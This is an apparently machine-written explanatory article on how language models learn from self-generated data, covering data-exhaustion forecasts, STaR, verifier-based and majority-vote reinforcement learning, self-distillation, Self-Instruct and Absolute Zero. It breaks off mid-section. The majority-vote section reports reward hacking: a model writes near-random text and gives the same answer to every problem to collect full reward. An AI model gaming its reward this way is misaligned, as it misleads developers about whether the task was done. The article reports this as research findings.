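# Self-generated training data and the declining reliance on human data in AI systems

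## What is self-generated training data?

Self-generated training data is material that an AI model produces and developers then use to train the same model or its successor. It can be an answer to a question, a new question, a grade on an answer, or a record of what the model did in a computer environment. Human data, by contrast, consists of books, web pages, exam questions, worked solutions and ratings that people wrote.

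In WBUR's radio discussion *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?*, Ari Morcos, who runs the data company DatologyAI, described how people used to do much more of this work by hand. In the 2010s they labelled every training example (this picture shows a cat, that one a dog), and a large dataset held about a million examples. Late in that decade, self-supervised learning, in which the data itself contains the right answer, made the labels unnecessary, and datasets grew roughly a millionfold. People still had to write the text, and self-generated data is an attempt to do without some of that writing too.

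### From raw text to assistant

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, can serve as the example.

In pretraining, developers collect a large body of mostly human text and split it into tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 English words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. This happens trillions of times. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the researchers behind the Olmo 3 model focused on removing duplicates, selecting documents by quality and changing the data mixture from stage to stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if it were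 continuing an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train the model to reproduce good responses to example requests. From these examples it learns to follow instructions, set out its reasoning and refuse some requests.

In reinforcement learning, usually part of post-training, the model learns from text it wrote itself, so it needs no example responses to copy. The model writes several responses, a verifier gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The verifier can be a person, another model, a proof checker, or a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key.

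### Four things people can supply

Across these stages, people can contribute text, tasks, answers and judgements of quality. For example, a model might be trained on this problem: "A school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils and divides the pencils equally among 4 classes. How many pencils does each class get?" If people supply all the data, the model learns language and arithmetic from human-written books and forum posts during pretraining, a teacher writes the problem, someone writes out the solution (12 × 8 = 96, 96 ÷ 4 = 24), and someone marks the model's attempts.

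Answers are the easiest of the four to leave to the model. It writes, say, sixteen solutions to a problem, a program keeps those that end in the correct answer, 24, and the developers train on what remains. People still supply the problem and its correct answer.

Developers can also remove the need for people to judge the solutions. Without an answer key, they can treat the number that most of the sixteen solutions reach as correct. This works if eleven solutions reach 24, the correct answer. If eleven add 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them, and so reach 5, training makes the mistake more common. Checking the answer with a calculator program that evaluates 12 × 8 ÷ 4 is safer, but a person or program must first translate the word problem into that expression and can make the same mistake in doing so.

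The model can also write the problems itself, as Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, does with programming tasks. The problems then need to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model to learn from. On WBUR, Morcos compared this to teaching a middle-school pupil, who learns nothing from more addition or from calculus.

That leaves text, which a model can produce only after it has learned to write, whether it is rewriting a textbook chapter or creating a new one. Stanford HAI cites SYNTHLLM, a family of models trained entirely on synthetic data, which does well but still trails the leading models on major benchmarks. Even in this case, the model that wrote the data had to learn language first. The phrase "without human data" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the four inputs the developers gave up, and at which stage.

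### Self-generated, synthetic and copied data

Synthetic data is any training data that a program or model generates. Self-generated data is the subset that comes from the model being trained, an earlier version of it, or the model's own actions in an environment. Usage varies in borderline cases. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), for instance, counts text from ordinary programs as "natural data" alongside human writing, and contrasts both with text that a language model has rewritten.

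That paper also distinguishes between two kinds of rewriter. An *external rewriter* is a model whose own training used more computation than the largest run in the study. A *bootstrapped rewriter* was trained on only a subset of the available data and with less computation than the model it helps to train. With an external rewriter, some of the improvement may come from distillation, the transfer of knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one. Distillation is useful and takes little computation, but it requires that somebody has already built the stronger model. A developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no stronger model to use and must work with a bootstrapped rewriter. An experiment in which a small model improves by training on a large model's answers is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can improve on its own.

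Hand-written simulators are a separate case. If an engineer writes a driving simulator, or a script that fills random numbers into the pencil problem, the output is synthetic, but the knowledge in it comes from the engineer. Once a model acts inside the simulator, the record of its actions is self-generated, though people still wrote the rules that decide success. Many systems combine self-generated data and human-written rules in this way.

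### Why developers want it

One reason to use self-generated data is cost. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) considers paying people to write more text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, the same order of magnitude as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models, by contrast, were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year.

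Developers also no longer pay people mainly for the volume of data they produce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes labelling companies such as Scale AI moving from crowd workers to credentialed experts, and an OpenAI project that reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Laboratories have put billions of dollars into reinforcement learning environments, according to IEEE Spectrum. Building an environment takes skilled work, but a model can then practise in it many times without an expert writing out each attempt.

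The other reason is that developers want models to do better than people. A model that copies a good accountant's spreadsheets has no better example to learn from. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data easily available from human experts or from things humans have built. Filtering raises the average quality of the data towards this ceiling but cannot raise it further. To exceed the ceiling, a model has to produce better examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. It can also practise on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is the famous precedent.

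It is unclear how much harder progress becomes above the ceiling. Forethought expects progress to slow rather than stop, but it bases this on argument rather than measurement and concedes that the ceiling is a vague concept. Forethought also acknowledges that data in many areas has already been approaching human quality, and that if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

### How much human text is there?

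The worry that human text will run out is the third reason, and the one with the most arithmetic behind it. Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024 with a new method. They estimated the stock of text on the indexed web as

S = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

where N is the number of pages, B the bytes of plain text per page, T the tokens per byte, g the yearly growth rate, and y − y₀ the years since the base year. Google's index gave them about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl gave about 7,000 bytes per page, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. They put growth at between 0 and 10% a year. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens; their simulation, which carries the uncertainty in each factor, gives a median of 510 trillion.

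| Raw stock, before any adjustment | Median, trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | none given |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | none given |

Not all of this is usable. From earlier filtering experiments, the researchers judged that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. But developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which the researchers treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the work by Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

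The estimate of demand for training data averages two projections. The first extends the trend across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Their training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens by the end of that period. The second projection starts from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and a fixed budget of C operations is best spent on about 20 tokens per parameter. A dataset of D tokens therefore calls for a model with D/20 parameters, so C = 6D²/20 and D = √(20C/6).

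Demand for training text is projected to reach the available supply in 2028 at the median, with a range from 2026 to 2032, when a training set would contain about 400 trillion tokens. The trend alone gives nearly the same date, since training sets growing 2.4 times a year would go from 10 trillion tokens to 400 trillion in a little over four years. The date moves earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI put exhaustion at 2027 if developers use five times that ratio, and at 2025 if they use a hundred times.

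Epoch's *Will we run out of ML data?*, which presented the 2022 version of these forecasts, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It assumed good data was about half curated material such as books and papers, and counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can do better than curated collections and that repeating text does little harm, so the estimate rose sharply.

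Stanford HAI's 2026 survey repeats the 2026–2032 range without a new count of the stock, and reports that leading researchers have publicly said high-quality text is already exhausted. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls it plausible that public text will run out before 2027. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because several of the leading companies no longer disclose the size of their training sets.

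### Running out of text is not running out of signal

Training signal is whatever in the data improves the model, and the amount depends only loosely on the number of words. For example, Morcos said on WBUR that the web has many summaries of *Hamlet* and a model needs only some of them. He thinks better use of existing data could bring a hundredfold improvement, though he sells this as a service.

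*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) provides a more direct test by training two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with only 10 billion tokens of raw documents and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. One model was trained on the documents four times, and the other was trained on them once, with added text that reasons through their contents. The two performed about equally well at first, but the model trained on repeated text then levelled off or improved slowly, while the other kept improving, most clearly on mathematics. Repetition alone had therefore not exhausted what a model could learn from the documents. The result does not show that 10 billion tokens are enough, because the added reasoning had to come from an already trained model and drew on what that model had learned from other data.

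More data also does not help if it is the wrong kind. Forethought distinguishes between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A collection of finished spreadsheets, however large, does not show the steps an analyst takes to build one, and generating more finished spreadsheets would not fill that gap.

When answers are easy to check, a model can produce useful training signal with hardly any new human text. For example, it can attempt a problem sixteen times and have a verifier check each attempt. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data promising in mathematics, programming and games for this reason, but were unsure about ordinary prose, which has no comparable check. The evidence in 2026 is still divided along similar lines. Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data helps in post-training, but sees no definitive evidence that it can fully offset a shortage of real text in pretraining.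 Mixing synthetic data with real text can speed up pretraining five- to tenfold at scale, but the final model does not surpass one trained on real data.

### Closed and open loops

Model output can enter later training data through a developer's own process or from the outside world. The first route is a closed loop, in which the developer samples from a model, filters the samples and trains on them, as with the sixteen pencil solutions. The developer knows which text came from a model and which version wrote it, and can throw out a bad batch.

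In an open loop, a model's output reaches the public or users before it becomes training data. For example, someone posts a chatbot's article on a website, a crawler collects the page a year later, and it ends up in a pretraining set with no label. Or users react to a model's replies, and a company trains the next version on the conversations. On WBUR, Morcos drew much the same distinction between intentional synthetic data and the accidental kind that arrives through "AI slop". Model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety after repeated training on model output, can in principle occur in either loop, but in an open one the developer may not know how much model output the data contains. Open loops also make human text harder to count. Villalobos and colleagues excluded AI-generated text when they estimated the size of the whole web from the number of internet users, but a crawler collects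 pages without identifying whether a person or a model wrote them.

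## How does a model learn from its own answers?

When a model answers questions that people supply, developers can repeat the filtering described above for the pencil problem. The retrained model answers the questions again, and its correct answers become the next training set. Researchers call the filtering step rejection sampling.

### Sample, check, keep, retrain

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned this cycle into a way of teaching a model to reason. They had thousands of questions with correct answers but almost no worked solutions, and they wanted the model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that comes before an answer. Their model was GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

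1. Show the model about ten questions with worked reasoning, then a new question, and let it write its own reasoning and answer.
2. Compare the answer with the answer key, and discard the attempt if the two differ.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and let it write reasoning that leads there. Keep the reasoning if it arrives at the answer, and delete the hint.
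4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J (train it further) on everything kept, and go back to step 1 with the new model.

CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. GPT-J got 36.6% of them right after seeing only the ten examples, 60.0% after training on the correct answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, which is thirty times larger and was also trained on the answers alone, got 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems like the pencil problem, STaR raised the model's score from 3.1% to 10.7%.

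STaR uses hints because a model that trains only on problems it can already solve learns nothing from the rest and stops improving. Without hints, STaR reached 68.8% on CommonsenseQA. Hints also helped the model learn addition faster, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. They made little difference on GSM8K.

Zelikman and colleagues made one attempt per question. Taking several is more expensive but finds more correct solutions. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

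1 − (1 − 0.3)^8 = 1 − 0.058 ≈ 0.94

so about 94% of problems yield something to train on. A thousand problems would give about 2,400 correct solutions, where a single pass would give 300.

The calculation assumes that all the problems are equally hard, but real problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and a 5% chance in the other half. It still averages 30%, but eight attempts per problem produce at least one correct solution on only 67% of problems, and about 92% of the solutions kept come from the easy half. If the model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, extra attempts solve no additional problems.

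### Right answers from wrong reasoning

STaR checks only the final answer. In the pencil problem, a solution that simply adds the three numbers, 12 + 8 + 4, also gives the correct answer, 24, so it passes and the model trains on it.

Correct answers reached through bad reasoning are common on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of its attempts and guesses among five options on the other 70%. A fifth of the guesses are right, which is 14% of all attempts. In total, 44% of attempts pass the check, and nearly a third of those contain worthless reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, the share rises to more than half.

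Zelikman and colleagues found examples in their model's output of correct answers that did not follow from the reasoning. One question asked where Billy might have been while he drank coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was therefore "train station", which matched the answer key. The model had been given hints during training and had apparently learned that the hinted answer was always right, regardless of the reasoning before it.

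This kind of error harms models once it enters their training data. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of those answers had faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsensical. A proof checker avoids the problem by checking every step, but most subjects have no equivalent.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

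STaR throws wrong attempts away. Reinforcement learning with a verifier uses them too, by making them less likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give the standard form of the update:

∇J = E[ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with A(y) = r(y) − average reward on problem x

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that would make that solution more likely. The verifier's reward r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage A(y) sets the size and sign of the change. If r(y) replaces A(y), wrong solutions have zero weight and drop out, which is why Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

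Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If only one is correct, its advantage is +0.875. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of only +0.125, and the single failure has −0.875. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the most influence. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the method, also divides the advantages by the spread of rewards within the group. When all eight attempts have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and, as *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) points out, the group contributes nothing to the update. This is why, in practice, problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

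STaR collects a whole dataset before it retrains the model, whereas reinforcement learning usually takes fresh samples after every small update, so training targets the model's current mistakes. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model, was trained this way straight after pretraining. People still have to supply the problems and give the verifier an answer key or a set of tests.

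### The model as judge

A verifier has no answer key for judging whether a letter is tactful or a refusal is reasonable. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model judges its own answers against a list of principles written by people. The model first answers harmful requests, criticises each answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. The developers use these choices to train a second model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. People express their views on harm in the principles instead of rating thousands of answers, although Anthropic continued to use human ratings of helpfulness.

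In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method that researchers at Meta and New York University published in 2024, the same model writes several answers to a request and scores them against a written rubric. Training then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the updated model writes and scores the next batch.

Both methods assume that judging an answer is easier than writing one. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) agree that this is often true, but object that the model's current ability to judge limits what it can learn. A judge that mistakes length for quality will reward long answers on every subject, and training will make long answers more common.

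### Majority vote as a reward

In mathematics, a model can learn from its own solutions without a judge, because they can be scored by comparing their final answers. In *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for each that matched that answer and 0 for the others.

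Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, trained on the test questions without the answers. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. These scores are not comparable with ordinary ones because the model had practiced on the test questions, but a model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

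When the vote elects a common mistake, the damage grows with every round. Suppose that seven of sixteen solutions to the pencil problem make the addition mistake and reach 5, five correctly reach 24, and four reach other numbers. The vote picks 5. The average reward is 7/16, so each wrong solution that reached 5 has an advantage of about +0.56, and each correct solution has −0.44. Training pushes the model away from the right answer. If every round doubles the odds of the winning answer, the shares develop like this:

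| Rounds of training | Answer 5 (wrong) | Answer 24 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

At the start, sixteen attempts almost always include a correct one. After five rounds, they do so only 29% of the time, so even a developer who then obtained an answer key would have few correct answers to reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, rewarding a model for matching its most common answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that, after such training, failed some competition problems its own majority vote had originally solved.

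In one TTRL experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a single-attempt score more than 20 points above its original majority-vote score, even though on the account above, training should have done little more than make it repeat its usual answers. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong vote still gives the correct reward, 0, to every wrong solution that disagrees with it. On AIME 2024 the vote was initially right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers often differed from one another. But the 92% makes the rewards look more useful than they were, because giving 0 to every solution from a model that solves 12.9% of the problems would be correct about 87% of the time and teach the model nothing.

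*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation by looking at whole batches. A training step adds up the updates from many problems, 256 in the paper's runs, and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Wrong votes therefore matter only if they push the parameters in a common direction. If 77 of 256 votes are wrong and each pushes by one unit, the pushes add up to 77 units when they all point the same way, but only to about √77 ≈ 9 units when their directions are unrelated, like the steps of a random walk.

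To test this, the researchers corrupted the true rewards and measured the cosine between the expected updates with and without the corruption. The cosine is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Flipping 20% by a rule based on solution length cut it to 0.29, and flipping about 30% this way made it slightly negative. Majority voting behaved like the random flips, with a cosine of 0.997.

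Training on some problems also improved the model's answers to others. The model's vote was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in sampling would produce.

Rewards based on true answers still helped more. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote among 64 solutions rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote-based rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on an answer key. These training runs were also short and used a single model from the Qwen family, whose members can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

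### What happens when training on votes continues

Shafayat and colleagues ran vote-based training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B for hundreds of steps. When the model trained on two of the three problem sets, its best scores matched those of a model trained on true answers. The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. When the model trained on this set, its accuracy on separate test problems rose quickly, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model with access to the true answers kept improving. Training on an easier set led to the same collapse after more than two passes through it.

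The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The vote measures only whether the model's solutions agree, so all of them earned full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model scores well on the reward without doing what the developers wanted.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that trained on science questions. For one question, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. For another, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. But it gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and received full reward each time.

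This is consistent with the finding that wrong votes cancel out, because a habit of answering 0 is an error that every problem shares, so it does not cancel. Wilson and colleagues stopped at a much earlier step than the one where the DAPO run collapsed, and even over nine steps they saw errors build up slightly faster than a random walk would. The small batch size may have contributed to the collapse, since the DAPO run used 16 problems per step and Wilson and colleagues found that the useful signal dominated only beyond a few dozen.

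Small problem sets seem safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer per problem. All its attempts at a problem then got the same score, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped before it could do harm. This may partly explain why TTRL looked so stable.

They tried three remedies for larger sets. Keeping true answers for 1% of the problems was enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third, which the developer can identify by how strongly the solutions agree, delayed the collapse and brought results close to those from true answers. Taking all the votes once, from the original model, also kept training stable with no apparent drawback. The evidence on this last remedy conflicts, because Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but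 produced far less of the useful update. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a vote only when agreement is strong and using the remaining problems to teach the model which answers to avoid.

### Writing its own study notes

Zweiger and colleagues think a model improves more reliably when it has something new to learn from. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. If the passage says a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might note that construction began in 1924. A copy of the model trains on the notes and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the notes helped, the original model trains on them as an example of good note-writing. The researchers tried GRPO for training the note-writing, found it unstable and went back to rejection sampling.

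After training on the passages themselves, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. With SEAL's notes, it answered 47.0% correctly, and these notes worked better than those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. People supplied the passages, as well as the questions and answers used to judge the notes.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC. It picked from a menu of tools that people had built, such as rotating the example grids or changing the learning rate. After reinforcement learning, 29 of its 40 choices (72.5%) led to a solved puzzle, up from 8 (20%). The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and the researchers had selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

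SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. As the model works through one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declines, according to The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder*. The method is also slow. Testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing a thousand sets one after another would take 8 to 13 hours.

*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to single questions. The model writes five practice problems that resemble the user's question, solves them, trains briefly on the unchecked solutions and only then answers. The researchers report an average gain of 6.44 percentage points on seven mathematics benchmarks, but their starting scores look low. In their tests, Qwen3-8B scored 42.6% on MATH-500 before training and 54.6% after it. Zuo and colleagues measured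 82.3% for the same model without this extra training, also with its long reasoning mode switched off. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a poor set-up.

### Self-distillation

A verifier gives a whole solution one score, which does not show which step helped. Self-distillation gives a signal for every token. The same model acts as student and teacher, but only the teacher receives a hint, such as the correct answer or an error message. The student writes a solution. At each point in that text, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student learns to write without the hint the way it would with the hint. STaR's hints served the same purpose, but STaR could only keep or discard whole solutions.

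Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, who studied the method's effects on safety, write the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = E_{y ~ π_θ(· | x)} [ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) ) ]

where x is the problem, f the hint, y the student's solution and y_<t the part of it before token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The training program holds the teacher's side fixed during each step. Otherwise the teacher could close the gap by ignoring the hint.

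Suppose the student has written "12" in the pencil problem. It gives a plus sign 60%, a multiplication sign 30% and everything else 10%. The teacher, which has seen the solution, gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. The divergence at this token is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 1.23

and training reduces it mainly by making the plus sign less likely. Where the hint makes no difference to the next token, the divergence is zero and nothing changes.

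Much depends on the hint the teacher receives. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) compares two well-known versions: on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher sees the true answer, and SDPO, in which it sees feedback such as a program's execution record. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) mentions that the hint can even be a majority-vote solution, which removes the need for an answer key but also lets the teacher pass on a common mistake.

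*DualOPSD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger recent gains. In OPSD the teacher never changes, so it can keep recommending steps that the student's training rejects. DualOPSD adjusts the teacher after every student update. Across three Qwen3 models and three mathematics benchmarks, it scored 9.83 percentage points higher than OPSD. Because OPSD is also a form of self-distillation, this comparison does not show how much either method improves on the original model. The teacher also still had access to a reference solution.

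Self-distillation is weakest on very hard problems. The student's attempts there are mostly wrong, so the teacher has to predict how a mistaken solution should continue. *VASPO* (2026) lists the resulting unreliable guidance among the known failures, along with trouble in models that write long chains of thought. Imitating the teacher more closely also doesn't always help the student on new problems, according to *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026). One response is to combine the verifier's signal with the teacher's. In RLSD, a method described in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, the verifier determines whether a solution becomes more or less likely, and the hint affects only the size of each token's update.

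## How does a model invent its own problems?

Every method described so far needs someone to supply problems, passages or requests, but a model can write these too. Early attempts gave the model a few examples and asked for more. Later systems train the model to write problems of the right difficulty, so they need to reward good problems as well as good answers.

### Growing a task list from human examples

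Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wanted to teach GPT-3, a base model, to follow instructions using data that GPT-3 had written. They and their lab colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one example, and put them in a pool. Each round then had four steps:

1. Show the model eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and let it write new ones.
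2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, in which the answer comes from a short list of labels.
3. Let the model write an input and an output for the instruction. In classification tasks it chooses the label first and then writes an input to fit, because otherwise it favours one label. Given a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
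4. Discard malformed and repetitive tasks, and add the rest to the pool.

The repetition filter used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. A new instruction had to score below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, against every instruction already in the pool.

GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct, and 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 (ROUGE-L against reference answers, out of 100). InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

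Data with so many errors could help this much because GPT-3 was so poor at following instructions to begin with. It usually responded with irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. Most of the faulty examples still had the right format, so the model could learn from them what an answer looks like. A GPT-3 that had already learned this from a large set of human-written tasks improved much less, with its score rising from 49.5 to 51.6.

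Self-Instruct filters out repetition but, unlike Absolute Zero, does not check whether the outputs are correct or whether a task is too easy or too hard for the model.

### Programs as problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Reinforcement learning trains both roles, which share parameters. The problems concern short Python programs, so a computer can find the correct answer by running the program.

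Each problem comes from a triplet (p, i, o), made up of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input, so that o = p(i). The pencil problem could become a program that multiplies the number of boxes by the pencils per box and divides by the number of classes. With the input (12, 8, 4), it returns 24. Hiding one part of the triplet turns it into one of three types of task:

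- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 24.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Both (12, 8, 4) and (6, 4, 1) are correct. Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs, so it accepts either.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests that program on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

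The unseen pairs matter because a wrong program can fit a few examples. A program that adds its three inputs also returns 24 for (12, 8, 4), but it fails on (6, 10, 3) because it returns 19 instead of 20.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees several earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output, so the proposer never has to supply the answer. Python rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use packages that could interfere with the computer. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, though a program that flips a coin would pass half the time. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.

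Valid triplets go into a memory that supplies later examples. The researchers seeded it with a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it.

### How difficult should a problem be?

To estimate the difficulty of a proposed problem, Absolute Zero has the solver attempt it several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

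r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The proposer earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise, harder problems earn more.

R-Zero, a related system from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, starts with two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver. It has no Python program to supply the answer, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree, as Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, describe it, and there is a penalty for repetition. A simple function with this peak is 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the share of answers that match the most common one. For eight attempts, the two rules give:

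| Number of attempts | Absolute Zero's reward if this many are correct | Reward with a 50% peak if this many agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot happen |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's rule appears to favour the hardest problems, but the solver often fails all eight attempts at a very hard problem, and the proposer then gets nothing. If each attempt has a probability q of succeeding, the expected reward is

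E[r] = (1 − q) − (1 − q)^8

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second removes the reward of 1 that 1 − s would give when every attempt fails. The expected reward is 0.13 for a problem the solver has a 2% chance of solving. It peaks at 0.65 when the chance is about 26%, and falls to 0.50 at 50%. With more attempts per problem, the peak moves towards harder problems, to a chance of about 6% with 64 attempts.

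The argument for a 50% peak is that a pass-or-fail reward varies most there. For a pass rate q, the variance is q(1 − q), and *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this variance sets a lower bound on how much a model can expect to improve from a problem. The variance is 0.25 at 50% and still 0.19 at 26%, so the two rules differ less than they appear to in the table.

More importantly, Absolute Zero measures correctness using a program that determines the right answer whether or not the solver can find it. R-Zero instead measures how much the solver's answers agree with each other, so a vague question can earn the challenger the highest reward by splitting those answers evenly.

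### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score gives each subject equal weight.

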